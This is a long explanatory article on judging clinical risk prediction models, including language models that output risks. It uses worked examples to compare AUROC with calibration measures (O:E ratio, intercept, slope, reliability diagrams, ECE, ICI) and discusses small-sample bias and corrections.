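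### When ranking is enough

If a ward has time to review only ten patients, it needs to know which ten have the highest risk. With either Model A or Model B, the ward would choose patients from the high group, so Model B's inflated risks do no harm here. About four of the ten would have the event, compared with fewer than one on average among ten patients chosen at random. *Beyond predictive metrics* describes a simulation of this kind of decision for hospital readmissions, in which a member of staff selects the two highest-ranked eligible patients each day.

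Another reason to compare ranking first is that wrong risk values are easier to repair than a wrong order. Changing Model B's outputs from 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90 to 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40 turns it into Model A. This correction, called recalibration, requires outcomes from suitable patients but no new model. A strictly increasing correction cannot improve a poor ranking, and *proxymate* (2026) concludes that fixing one requires a different model or better input data. A developer choosing between several models may therefore reasonably compare AUROC first, then recalibrate the model with the highest value.

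Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024) defend AUROC in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, writing mainly about models that schools use to predict which students will drop out. They point out that accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly, doesn't measure calibration either. Accuracy also looks high whenever one outcome is much more common than the other, whereas random scores always give an AUROC of 0.5. They accept that AUROC does not reward good calibration and recommend adding another measure when calibration matters. Van Calster and colleagues take a similar position, including both AUROC and a calibration plot in their essential set.

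The case for judging models by how they rank patients is stronger than the case for using AUROC to do it. AUROC measures ranking across the whole list, but a ward with ten places needs the right patients in the top ten. Correcting the order of patients 10 and 11 would raise AUROC by the same amount as correcting the order of patients 500 and 501, but only the first correction could change which patients the staff see. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* warns that AUROC can mislead developers comparing models for this sort of task.

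A hospital also can't use a ranking to decide whether ten is the right number of places. On a quiet day, the ten highest-ranked patients might each have a risk of 2%, which might not justify a review, but Model B would give each of them 20%.

### Where the size of the risk matters

Fixed treatment thresholds show most clearly why ranking patients correctly is not enough. If doctors in the 1,000-patient example treat everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more, Model A leads them to treat 300 patients, of whom 60 have the event. Model B leads them to treat all 1,000. The additional 700 include 14 with the event and 686 without it. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) also objects that AUROC discards the size of the scores, which threshold-based decisions depend on. As with NYUTron's flags, a different cut-off for Model B would select the same 300 patients, but the hospital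 would need outcome data to find it.

Individual patients usually need to know their actual risk. If a patient in the low group asked about the chance of a complication, a doctor using Model B would say 20%, when the true figure is 2%. The patient might then refuse a worthwhile operation. Telling the patient that 300 of the 1,000 are at higher risk would be accurate but would not help much with the decision.

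Comparisons across hospitals can go wrong even when every hospital's model ranks its own patients well. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients like those in the example. The first uses Model A, the second uses Model B, and both report an AUROC of 0.82. A regional team offers 200 places in a prevention programme to the patients with the highest predicted risks. All 200 go to the second hospital, 100 to its high group and 100 to half of its middle group. These patients have about 50 events in total. If the team had used the true risks, it would have chosen the high groups at both hospitals, who have 80 events.

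Comparing AUROCs from different datasets is also unreliable, because the highest possible AUROC depends on the mix of patients. Van Calster and colleagues advise against comparing models directly in this way. A fall in AUROC at a new hospital might mean that the model ranks patients less well there, or only that the patients are more alike.

*Model-based ROC (mROC) curve* (2020) offers a way to investigate such differences. Researchers calculate the ROC curve that the predicted risks at the new hospital would produce if they were correct. If the model is well calibrated there, this curve and the observed one converge as the number of patients grows. For Model A, both curves have an area of 0.82. Model B's risks imply an AUROC of 0.72, but the observed value is 0.82, which is evidence that the risks are wrong. The calculation requires every patient's predicted risk, so a reader who has only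 the published AUROC cannot do it.

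## Reliability diagrams, calibration intercept and calibration slope

Researchers check whether predicted risks are the right size by comparing them with outcomes. The simplest check compares the average predicted risk with the observed event rate, and the most detailed tests the predicted risk for every kind of patient. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) sets out four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before.

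| Level | What it demands | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the event rate | O:E ratio or calibration intercept |
| Weak | The risks are also neither too spread out nor too bunched together | Calibration intercept and slope |
| Moderate | Among patients given any particular risk, that share have the event | Reliability diagram |
| Strong | The predicted risk is right for every combination of patient characteristics in the model | Impossible in practice, though diagrams for subgroups help |

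The null model, which predicts a 7.4% risk for everyone, is moderately calibrated, so calibration results should be reported with an AUROC.

Strong calibration would require a perfect model. Its mathematical form would have to match reality, it would have to include every curved or combined effect of the predictors, and its estimates would have to be free of overfitting (learning chance patterns in the training data). Hospitals would also have to measure the predictors without error. Strong calibration is also hard to test for. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues simulated a model with four predictors that each took three values, which makes 81 kinds of patient. With 10,000 patients to build the model and 10,000 to test it, the observed rates for the 81 kinds still differed from the predicted risks. They matched almost perfectly only with 10 million patients for each step. A language model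 that reads clinical notes is a harder case because almost every note is unique.

The paper therefore recommends aiming for moderate calibration. It proves that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model are, on average, at least as good as treating everyone or treating no one, when the decision threshold sets the relative weight of the benefits and harms of treatment. Weak calibration does not guarantee this.

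### The average level of risk: O:E ratio and intercept

The O:E ratio divides the number of events that happened by the number the model expected, which is the sum of its predicted risks:

O:E = (sum of outcomes) / (sum of predicted risks)

For Model B this ratio is 74 / 330 = 0.22. A ratio below 1 means the risks are too high on average, and a ratio above 1 means they are too low. Language models can miss by this much on real patients. Lee and colleagues' figures for death in hospital give a ratio of about 0.08. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a language model that predicts type 2 diabetes within a year. Before correction, its mean predicted risk was 21.3% in a test group where 6.0% developed the disease, a ratio of 0.28, although its AUROC of 0.737 was about the same as a conventional model's.

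The *calibration intercept* measures the same error on the log-odds scale. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), and the logit of p is the natural logarithm of the odds. Researchers fit a logistic regression with one unknown number, a:

logit(probability of the event) = a + logit(predicted risk)

The intercept a is the amount to add to every patient's log-odds to make the average risk correct. It is 0 when the O:E ratio is 1, negative when the risks are too high, and positive when they are too low. Model B's intercept is −2.46, so its odds are about 12 times too high (e^2.46 ≈ 12). Van Calster and colleagues, in the STRATOS guidance, find the O:E ratio more intuitive than the intercept.

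### The spread of the risks: calibration slope

The *calibration slope* is the number b in a second regression, which also lets the spread of the risks change:

logit(probability of the event) = α + b × logit(predicted risk)

A slope of 1 means that the predicted risks are spread out by the right amount. A slope below 1 means that they are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, while a slope above 1 means that they are too close to the prevalence. A slope below 1 on new patients often comes from overfitting. In one simulated example, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues trained a correctly specified model on only 100 patients and got a slope of 0.80 on new ones. When they trained it on 10,000 patients, the slope was 1.00.

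The table adds an invented Model C to the two models from the 1,000-patient example.

| Model | Risk given to low, middle and high groups | Expected events | O:E ratio | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2%, 10%, 40% | 74 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 20%, 50%, 90% | 330 | 0.22 | −2.46 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.5%, 6%, 58.5% | 74 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.61 |

Model B's slope is close to ideal even though its risks are 4.5 times too high on average. The slope depends on the distances between patients' log-odds, and Model B gets the overall distance nearly right, with its low and high groups 3.58 apart compared with a true distance of 3.49. Adding any constant to everyone's log-odds would leave the slope unchanged.

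This makes the name "calibration slope" misleading. *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration* (Stevens and Poppe, 2018) examined 40 papers that used the slope and found that 30 explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration. If a paper reports only a slope of 0.95, that slope could come from a model like Model B.

Model C has the opposite fault. It predicts exactly the right number of events in total, so its O:E ratio and intercept are perfect, but its risk estimates are too extreme. With a treatment threshold of 10%, doctors would not treat the middle group, where 20 patients have the event.

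Both faults can occur together. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model for coronary artery disease that researchers tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The intercept was −1.04 and the slope was 0.63, so the predicted risks were too high and too extreme.

Papers should state which intercept they report. Software also prints α, the intercept from the second regression, which measures the average error only when the slope is 1. For Model C, α is −0.59, which looks like overestimation, although the average predicted risk is exactly right.

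There is no agreed limit for acceptable calibration error. In simulations with known true risks, Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, counted a model as weakly calibrated if its mean predicted risk was within 1 percentage point of the truth, its intercept was within 0.1 of 0 and its slope was within 0.1 of 1. At an event rate of 3%, he tightened the first limit to 0.3 points. These limits are demanding, as a logistic regression trained on 3,000 patients met them in about three-quarters of simulated samples at an event rate of 10% and in no more than half at 3%.

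### Drawing a reliability diagram

The calibration intercept and slope summarise a model's errors in two numbers, which can miss a curved pattern of errors. A reliability diagram shows the errors at each level of risk by plotting the observed event rate against the predicted risk, with a diagonal line marking perfect calibration. The predicted risks are too high where points fall below the diagonal and too low where points fall above it.

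The simplest way to draw a reliability diagram is to sort patients by predicted risk and split them into five or ten groups of equal size. Each group is a point, with its average predicted risk on the horizontal axis and its observed event rate on the vertical axis. In the 1,000-patient example, the three risk groups are the natural choice. Model A's points lie on the diagonal. Model B's lie far below it, with observed rates of 2%, 10% and 40% at predicted risks of 20%, 50% and 90%.

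The choice of groups in a reliability diagram can change how large the calibration errors appear. Model C's middle group has a predicted risk of 6% and an observed rate of 10%, while its high group has a predicted risk of 58.5% and an observed rate of 40%. Merging these groups would give a single point with a predicted risk of 23.5% and an observed rate of 20%. The diagram would then show a predicted risk that is 3.5 points too high, instead of one that is 4 points too low and another that is 18.5 points too high.

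Equal-width groups, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, can contain very different numbers of predictions. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) tests a model that estimates the chance that a sentence in a radiology report contains an error, but the same plotting problem arises with patient risk. Of 19,513 sentences, 12,377 fell in the lowest of ten equal-width groups, while the middle groups had only 113 to 301 each. In the lowest group, the average predicted probability was 0.4% and the observed error rate was 16.7%. Ten equal-size groups would have put at least six points in that range, showing whether the gap between predicted and observed rates was the same throughout it.

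A smooth calibration curve can be drawn without dividing patients into groups. Loess estimates the event rate at each predicted risk from patients with similar risks, giving the closest ones the most weight. Splines are curves made of smoothly joined pieces. The R package CalibrationCurves, available on CRAN, draws both. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues recommend loess unless the dataset is large, for example over 5,000 patients. The result depends on the method and on how much it smooths. Another kind of diagram uses isotonic regression, which assumes only that the event rate never falls as the predicted risk rises.

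Every reliability diagram should show uncertainty. In the example's high group, 40 of 100 patients had the event, so the 95% confidence interval for the event rate runs from 31% to 50%. For the middle group, it runs from 7% to 15%. For a smooth curve, researchers draw a confidence band around the line. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) also uses bands around the diagonal, which show how far a perfectly calibrated model's curve could stray by chance.

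The hierarchy paper recommends at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a smooth curve, and at least 100 of each for the intercept and slope. The 1,000-patient example has 74 events, which is too few for the curve or for the intercept and slope. The 95% confidence interval for Model B's slope would be about 0.77 to 1.12.

A histogram of the predicted risks beneath the diagram shows how many patients are at each risk level. Without one, a large error at 80% looks important even if only three patients had a predicted risk that high. Separate histograms for patients with and without the event are even better. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of the STRATOS guidance, lists this kind of plot as essential to report.

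Reliability diagrams for rare events need enlarged axes. If a model predicts a 2% risk for patients whose true risk is 4%, the point almost touches the diagonal on axes from 0 to 100%, although the predicted risk is half the true risk. In Model A, 900 of the 1,000 patients have a risk of 10% or less, and they would occupy one corner of the diagram. Researchers can add a second panel that covers only 0 to 15%, or use logarithmic axes.

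### When a language model writes the risk

The percentages that language models write tend to cluster on a few round values, such as the multiples of ten that Gu and colleagues found. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models' stated confidence was mostly a multiple of 5 and mostly between 80% and 100%. Jang and colleagues scored patients by token probabilities instead of written numbers, partly to get a finer-grained measure of risk.

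This clustering is a problem for equal-size groups. If a model gives 300 of 1,000 patients a risk of 10%, some boundaries between groups of 100 must fall among patients with identical predictions. The software may then split these patients by their order in the file, so groups with the same predicted risk will have different event rates by chance. It is better to plot one point for each value the model wrote, with its confidence interval and number of patients, and to merge only the rarest values with their neighbours.

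Model B gives no patient a risk between 20% and 50%, so a smooth curve across that gap is a guess. Smoothing can also hide clusters in a plot of the distribution of predicted risks. Säilynoja and colleagues suggest checking whether data are continuous if any one value makes up more than 2% of the sample. When a model writes its risks as percentages, a single value will often make up many times that share, so a bar for each value is safer than a smooth density curve.

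Answers of 0% and 100% make the intercept and slope impossible to calculate, because their log-odds are infinite. Researchers usually replace them with values such as 1% and 99%. The choice of values can change the slope a lot, because the log-odds is −4.6 for 1% but −9.2 for 0.01%. Studies should report the replacement values they use.

### A full case: the ADNEX ovarian cancer model

The external validation of ADNEX on 894 women with ovarian tumours also shows how the calibration measures work together. The model's developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and the validation used women recruited between 2015 and 2019. Van Calster and colleagues report the following results, with 95% confidence intervals, in the STRATOS guidance.

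| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 (0.89–0.93) | The model ranks patients well |
| O:E ratio | 1.23 (1.17–1.29) | 23% more cancers than the model expected |
| Calibration intercept | 0.81 (0.62–1.01) | Risks are too low on average |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 (0.83–1.05) | The spread is about right |

The model's predicted risks added up to about 353 cancers, but 434 women had cancer. The reliability diagram, drawn with ten equal-size groups and a loess curve, lies almost entirely above the diagonal, so the predicted risks were too low across almost the whole range. An intercept of 0.81 means that the true odds were about 2.2 times the predicted odds, so a woman with a predicted risk of 10% had a true risk of roughly 20%. Surgeons who used a 10% threshold for advanced surgery would in effect have been using a threshold of roughly 20%.

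Van Calster and colleagues then corrected the risks with a logistic regression fitted to the same 894 women. This brought the O:E ratio and slope to exactly 1, as it must when researchers fit and test a correction on the same patients. At the 10% threshold, the corrected model flagged 696 women instead of 578. The extra 118 included 13 with cancer and 105 with benign tumours, or about eight unnecessary operations for each additional cancer, which is within the nine that a 10% threshold implies are acceptable. Accuracy fell from 79% to 69%, so a team that judged the correction by accuracy would have rejected it, even though it improved calibration.

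### Why statisticians advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test

For many years, medical researchers checked calibration with the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. It splits patients into groups by predicted risk, usually ten, and compares the observed number of events in each group with the expected number:

H = sum over groups of (O − E)² / [E × (1 − E/n)]

Here O is the number of observed events in a group, E is the number expected and n is the number of patients. A large H gives a small p-value, which is evidence that the model is miscalibrated.

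The p-value depends heavily on the number of patients. Suppose a model predicts risks of 3%, 12% and 42% for the three groups in the 1,000-patient example, where the true rates are 2%, 10% and 40%. Then H is 3.3 and the p-value is 0.34, so researchers might report good calibration. With ten times as many patients and the same errors, H is 33 and the p-value is below 0.000001.

The test also depends on an arbitrary choice of groups, and it often misses small errors. In Ebrahim's simulations, when the predicted risks were wrong by 1 percentage point on average, the test detected a problem 35% of the time, and a newer test, EDGE, did so 40% of the time. *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023) proposes another test, which assesses moderate calibration and takes mean calibration into account. But a p-value from any of these tests doesn't show the size or direction of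 the error. A doctor needs to know both, and a reliability diagram with confidence intervals shows them.

### Diagrams for subgroups

A model can have a perfect reliability diagram and still give wrong risks to some kinds of patient. Suppose the 200 patients in Model A's middle group are 100 men, of whom 4 have the event, and 100 women, of whom 16 do. The model gives all of them a risk of 10%, and 10% have the event, so the point lies on the diagonal. But the predicted risk is more than twice the true rate for men and well below it for women. With a treatment threshold of 10%, doctors would treat all 100 men, and with a threshold of 12% they would treat none of the women. Separate diagrams for men and women would reveal these errors.

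The STRATOS guidance recommends reliability diagrams for subgroups of patients as a way to look beyond moderate calibration and to check whether a model is fair to different groups. The subgroups can be based on characteristics that the model does not use. For ADNEX, the guidance shows one diagram for women before menopause and one for women after it. For a language model, useful subgroups might include patients with short and long notes, or notes from different departments, because the text is the model's only information about a patient.

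The number of patients limits how finely researchers can divide them into groups. With 4 events among 100 men, the 95% confidence interval for the event rate runs from about 2% to just under 10%. Splitting the men by age as well would leave one or two events in each group, too few to show whether the predicted risks are right.

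## Expected calibration error and what simulation studies show about it

A reliability diagram shows where a model's risks are too high or too low, but a researcher comparing twenty models can't easily rank twenty diagrams. Machine-learning researchers usually want a single number, and the one they report most often is expected calibration error (ECE). They sort patients into groups by predicted risk, measure the gap between the average predicted risk and the observed event rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

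ECE = sum over groups of (n / N) × |average predicted risk − observed event rate|

Here n is the number of patients in the group and N is the total. In the 1,000-patient example, Model A has no gap in any group, so its ECE is 0. Model B's gaps are 18, 40 and 50 percentage points:

0.7 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.256

On average, Model B's risks are therefore 25.6 percentage points away from the event rate. All its errors are in the same direction, so this equals the difference between its mean predicted risk (33.0%) and the prevalence (7.4%). Model C's ECE is 0.037, although its O:E ratio is a perfect 1.

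The null model, which predicts 7.4% for everyone, also has an ECE of 0. This is a counterexample to Van Calster and colleagues' classification of ECE as strictly proper, which would mean that only the true probabilities achieve the best expected value.

### The version that compares confidence with accuracy

Many machine-learning papers calculate a different quantity under the same name. They group cases by the model's confidence in its chosen answer and compare that confidence with accuracy, as Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, do:

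ECE = sum over groups of (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

For a yes-or-no outcome, the two versions agree if no group mixes "yes" and "no" answers. Model B scores 0.256 on both. When a group does mix them, errors among the few patients with a high predicted risk may not show up in the score.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have an event. A model predicts a 5% risk for 950 patients, 10 of whom have the event, and a 95% risk for the other 50, 10 of whom also have it. Its confidence is 95% for every patient, because its predicted class is "no event" for the first group and "event" for the second. These classes are correct for 940 patients in the first group and 10 in the second, so accuracy is also 95% and the confidence-based ECE is 0. But the event rate among the 50 patients with a predicted risk of 95% is 20%, a gap of 75 points, and the ECE for predicted risk is 0.075.

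Lechuga López and colleagues tried to expose errors of this kind by calculating ECE separately for patients with and without a condition. They tested conventional neural networks, not language models, that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from MIMIC data. For a model that used only health records, ECE averaged 1.4 percentage points for all patients and 60.4 points for patients who had the condition. For MedFuse, which also uses chest X-rays, the averages were 2.1 and 49.2 points. They attribute the difference to overconfidence about rarer conditions.

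Much of that difference would appear even with perfectly calibrated risks, because the calculation sorts patients by an outcome that nobody knows when the model makes its prediction. Model A gives all 74 patients who have the event a risk below 50%, so it answers "no" for every one of them and is wrong each time, with a confidence of 98%, 90% or 60%. Its ECE among these patients is 0.75, although it is perfectly calibrated overall. Model B's ECE among the same patients is lower, at 0.34, only because its risks are inflated.

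The results for gastrointestinal bleeding, which 7% of the training patients had, fit this explanation. A model that gave everyone a 7% risk would have an error of about 93 points for patients with the condition and 7 points for those without it. The health-record model's errors were 91.6 and 6.9 points. When the researchers gave rare positive cases more weight in training, MedFuse's error among patients with the conditions fell, but its overall ECE rose from 2.1 to 4.9 points.

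Grouping patients by predicted risk, which is known in advance, is a safer way to look for hidden errors. In the example with 20 events, this means reporting the 75-point gap among the 50 patients with a predicted risk of 95%.

### How the choice of groups changes the result

Even with the right version of ECE, the same predictions can produce very different values depending on how patients are grouped. Model C's ECE is 0.037 when the three risk groups are kept separate. Merging the middle and high groups lowers it to 0.021 because their errors partly cancel. Putting all 1,000 patients in one group lowers it to 0 because the errors cancel completely.

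Very small groups cause the opposite problem. If each patient were a separate group, each observed rate would be 0 or 100%, and even Model A would have an ECE of 0.11. Papers often use 10 or 15 groups, but no number is right for every dataset. Equal-size groups avoid the crowding that can occur in equal-width groups, but they can combine high-risk patients whose predicted risks differ widely.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, explain why no better estimator can fully solve this. They study the squared form of ECE, which averages squared gaps. If a model's predictions can fall anywhere in some interval, then without further assumptions every estimator fails badly for some pattern of true risks. At predictions around 0.5, its average result can be wrong by at least 0.125, however many patients there are. This is because the data can't rule out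 very different event rates at nearly identical predicted risks, such as 7.50% and 7.51%.

In practice, researchers assume that event rates change fairly smoothly with predicted risk, which is reasonable for most models. The problem also largely disappears when a language model writes rounded percentages, because many patients then share each predicted risk.

### Errors that a single average conceals

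ECE does not indicate whether predicted risks are too high or too low. In the 1,000-patient example, a model that predicts 0% for everyone has an ECE of 0.074, and so does one that predicts 14.8% for everyone. With a treatment threshold of 10%, doctors would treat nobody using the first model and everyone using the second. Van Calster and colleagues note that ECE and similar summaries conceal the "nature and direction" of miscalibration.

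*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the average error into overconfidence and underconfidence. This split is useful for classification but can confuse clinical readers. For a patient with a predicted risk of 6%, overconfidence means being too sure that the event will not happen, so the true risk is higher than 6%. All of Model C's ECE counts as overconfidence, because its low risks are too low and its high risks are too high. For patients, separating risks that are too low from risks that are too high makes more sense. Each group contributes 0.0185, half of Model C's ECE.

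When events are rare, ECE can be small even for a poor model. If 1% of patients have an event and a model predicts 0% for everyone, its ECE is only 0.01, although it misses every event. A model that predicts 2% for everyone also scores 0.01, while predicting twice as many events as occur. A paper that calls an ECE of 0.01 excellent should therefore also give the prevalence.

The average also gives no extra weight to errors near a decision threshold. With a 10% threshold, Model C's errors change treatment only in the middle group, which contributes 0.008 of the total 0.037.

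### Replacing groups with a smooth curve

The *integrated calibration index* (ICI) does not require choosing how to group patients. Austin and Steyerberg (2019), in *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics*, define it as the vertical distance between a smooth calibration curve and the diagonal, averaged over patients. Parts of the curve that cover more patients therefore count more.

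They also define E50 and E90, the median and 90th percentile of the same distances, and compare them with an older measure, Emax, the largest distance. For Model C, E50 is 1.5 points, the average is 3.7 points and Emax is 18.5 points, so most patients have small errors and a few have large ones. The R package pmcalibration calculates all of these measures from a calibration curve, according to R-universe's *Package 'pmcalibration'*.

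Austin and Steyerberg compared four models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, testing them on 6,932 patients.

| Model | ICI | E50 | E90 | Emax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.238 |
| Logistic regression with curved effects | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.227 |
| Boosted regression trees | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.039 | 0.182 |
| Random forest | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.063 | 0.066 |

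The random forest has the worst ICI and the best Emax. Emax can come from a part of the curve with hardly any patients, so it is very uncertain. For the logistic regression with curved effects, the 95% confidence interval for Emax ran from 0.08 to 0.44. ICI and E50 are better measures than Emax of the errors for most patients, although a doctor who mainly treats very high-risk patients might care more about the large errors.

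The integrated calibration index (ICI) depends on how researchers fit the calibration curve, just as ECE depends on how they group the predictions. Like ECE, it doesn't show whether predicted risks are too high or too low, and it has the same problems with rare events.

### Why small samples make good models look bad

ECE and ICI are usually too high in small samples. With few patients, the observed event rate differs from the true rate by chance. Both measures average the absolute differences between predicted and observed risk, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out.

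The 1,000-patient example leaves out chance. If events happened randomly at the true risks, Model A's ECE would average about 0.010 instead of 0, even though the model is perfectly calibrated. With patients in the same proportions, the average would be about 0.032 for 100 patients and about 0.003 for 10,000.

Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this *folding*. Suppose researchers could repeat a validation study many times and measure the error at one point on the calibration curve. The estimates would spread around the true error, and some might fall on the other side of zero. Taking absolute values folds those estimates back onto the positive side, which raises the average. If the estimates follow a normal distribution with true error e and standard error σ, the average absolute estimate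 is:

σ × √(2/π) × exp(−e² / 2σ²) + e × [2Φ(e/σ) − 1]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the true error is 0, the formula gives 0.80σ, which the researchers call the noise floor. In one of their examples, the true error is 0.010 and the average absolute estimate is 0.025. At another point, the true error is 0.045 and the average is only 0.047, because few estimates cross zero. The bias is therefore worst for well-calibrated models in small samples.

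Sadatsafavi and colleagues measured this bias in simulations where they could calculate the true ICI. In one set, risk depended on a patient characteristic and its square, but the prediction model left out the square. In the other, the model left out the combined effect of two characteristics. They fitted each model to 1,000 simulated patients, tested it on 250 to 4,000 others, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. They also tested the true risks, whose ICI should be 0.

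For the true risks, ICI averaged 0.025 when the researchers drew the curve with loess, and E90 averaged 0.046. A reader could easily mistake these values for real miscalibration. The average bias was smaller, at 0.009, for the miscalibrated models, whose average true ICI ranged from about 0.014 to 0.080 depending on the setting.

They then looked for the same effect in real patients, using GUSTO-I, a trial of heart-attack treatments with 40,830 patients, of whom 7.0% died within 30 days. They set aside 32,000 patients for validation and built two logistic regressions with the same seven patient characteristics, such as age and diabetes. They fitted one to all 8,830 remaining patients and the other to only 500 of them. They tested both models on random samples of the validation patients, and repeated the procedure 100 times with new random splits.

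| Patients in validation sample | Average ICI, model built on 8,830 patients | Average ICI, model built on 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0130 | 0.0194 |
| 2,000 | 0.0071 | 0.0170 |
| 8,000 | 0.0048 | 0.0164 |
| 32,000 | 0.0044 | 0.0159 |

For the model built on 8,830 patients, the average ICI fell from 13.0 per thousand in test samples of 500 patients to 4.4 in the largest samples, although the model did not change within each repetition. A perfectly calibrated model would have averaged 12.0 in samples of 500, so nearly all of the 13.0 was noise. The model built on 500 patients was poorly calibrated, and its ICI fell much less. Its ICI was 3.6 times that of the better model in the largest samples but only 1.5 times in samples of 500, so small samples also make it harder to tell a good model from a bad one.

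### Comparing small and large groups of patients

This bias is a serious problem for fairness studies, which often compare a model's calibration across ethnic groups, because minority groups usually have fewer patients in the data. If Model A's risks were correct for everyone, and a hospital tested it on 10,000 patients from the majority and 100 from a minority, the average ECEs would be about 0.003 and 0.032. The minority's ECE would be about ten times higher even though the model was equally well calibrated for both groups.

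*Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) compared patients with light and dark skin and found that many calibration measures favoured the light-skinned group. Further analysis showed that these differences came from the unequal numbers of patients in the two groups.

*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) recommends using unbiased measures or testing the same number of patients from each group. Researchers can equalize the numbers by repeatedly drawing random samples of the smaller group's size from the larger group. But equal numbers do not remove the bias if event rates differ. Among 500 patients with a true risk of 2%, the observed rate is typically off by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points among 500 patients with a true risk of 20%.

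Some differences between groups may be real. A model may well be less accurate for a group that had few patients in its training data, and the same shortage in the test data makes that hard to prove. Sadatsafavi and colleagues warn that the bias can obscure such legitimate concerns. When a small group has a high ECE, the right conclusion is often that the study needs more patients from that group.

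### Corrected estimates

Squared errors are the easiest to correct. On average, the square of an estimated error exceeds the true squared error by exactly σ², the variance of the estimate, so the *debiased ECE* subtracts an estimate of σ². The result is an average squared error, which is harder to interpret than a gap in percentage points.

For ICI, Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommend Global Inversion when the bias is likely to be large. It shrinks every distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal by the same factor, chosen so that the shrunken distances plus random noise would produce the observed ICI. If the observed ICI is no larger than the noise floor, the corrected value is 0. The corrected E50 and E90 come from the same shrunken distances.

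In the simulations with true risks, this method cut the average loess-based ICI from 0.025 to 0.008. In GUSTO samples of 500 patients, it cut the better model's average from 13.0 to 6.7 per thousand, still above the 3.9 found with 32,000 patients. When the model was truly miscalibrated, the correction did not make individual estimates much more accurate. The typical distance from the true ICI fell from 12.7 to 12.4 per thousand with loess, and rose from 10.9 to 12.0 with another smoothing method.

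Other estimators avoid groups in different ways. *Smooth ECE* takes a weighted average over patients with similar predicted risks and sets the width of that range automatically. Chatterjee and Barber's *rankECE* sorts patients by predicted risk and multiplies each patient's error (the outcome minus the predicted risk) by the next patient's error. If the model is well calibrated, the products average about 0 because the errors are unrelated. If predicted risks are too high in some range, neighboring errors there both tend to be negative, so their product tends to be positive. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared ECE.

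To compute Berta and colleagues' V-ECE, researchers fit a recalibration function on four-fifths of the patients and use it to guess whether each remaining patient's predicted risk is too low or too high. They record the outcome minus the risk if the guess is "too low" and the risk minus the outcome if it is "too high". They repeat this for each fifth and average the results. Wrong guesses lower the average, so V-ECE tends to underestimate calibration error.

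To test it, they took predictions from 176 binary classifiers and fitted a separate model to estimate the event rate at each predicted probability. They then drew new outcomes from those rates, so the calibration error of each classifier was known. Most methods that fit and measured calibration on the same cases overestimated this error in 69–98% of the draws, compared with 13–34% for versions of V-ECE.

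V-ECE was not clearly better at estimating the average absolute gap, which is what most papers mean by ECE. Its default version was statistically tied with ordinary ECE using 15 equal-size groups, and methods that reused the same cases were better at ranking the models on each dataset. V-ECE's typical estimate was 84% of the true value. An underestimate may be the more dangerous error for a hospital deciding whether to trust a model, so papers should report a corrected estimate alongside the ordinary one.

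### Limits of the simulation evidence

Researchers can use simulations to measure how far an estimate of calibration error is from the true value, because they set the true value. A simulation is not evidence of how well calibrated any particular clinical model is. How well its results apply in practice depends on how closely the simulated patients and predictions resemble real ones.

In Sadatsafavi and colleagues' simulations, about half of the patients or more had the event, while many clinical models predict events that affect a few percent. The GUSTO study is closer to practice, but the researchers did not know the true ICI and could only observe that the estimates changed with sample size. They also built and tested the models on patients from the same trial, so the study does not show how the models would perform at a new hospital.

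Berta and colleagues built their benchmark from classifiers for tabular data, many of them already well calibrated, and they caution that other kinds of model may be miscalibrated in different ways. The benchmark's known errors also depend on the model that estimated the event rates.

Language models that write round percentages can give hundreds of patients the same few risk values. The logistic regressions in the simulations and in GUSTO gave finely graded risks, so these results do not show how well loess or the corrections would work for such language models.

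### When ECE is informative

ECE is most useful for comparing several models, or one model before and after recalibration, on the same patients with the same groups. In Van Calster and colleagues' test, recalibrating ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model, reduced ECE from 0.091 to 0.017 and ICI from 0.094 to 0.014. Both reductions are large, but the recalibration was tested on the same patients used to fit it.

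An ECE far above what chance would produce is also informative by itself. Researchers can check this by keeping the predicted risks, simulating outcomes at those risks many times, and calculating ECE each time. This shows how a perfectly calibrated model would score with the same predictions and sample size. For Model B, the simulated ECE would average about 0.016, so chance cannot explain its actual ECE of 0.256. Lee and colleagues' average gap of 29 points for death in hospital is similarly too large to dismiss.

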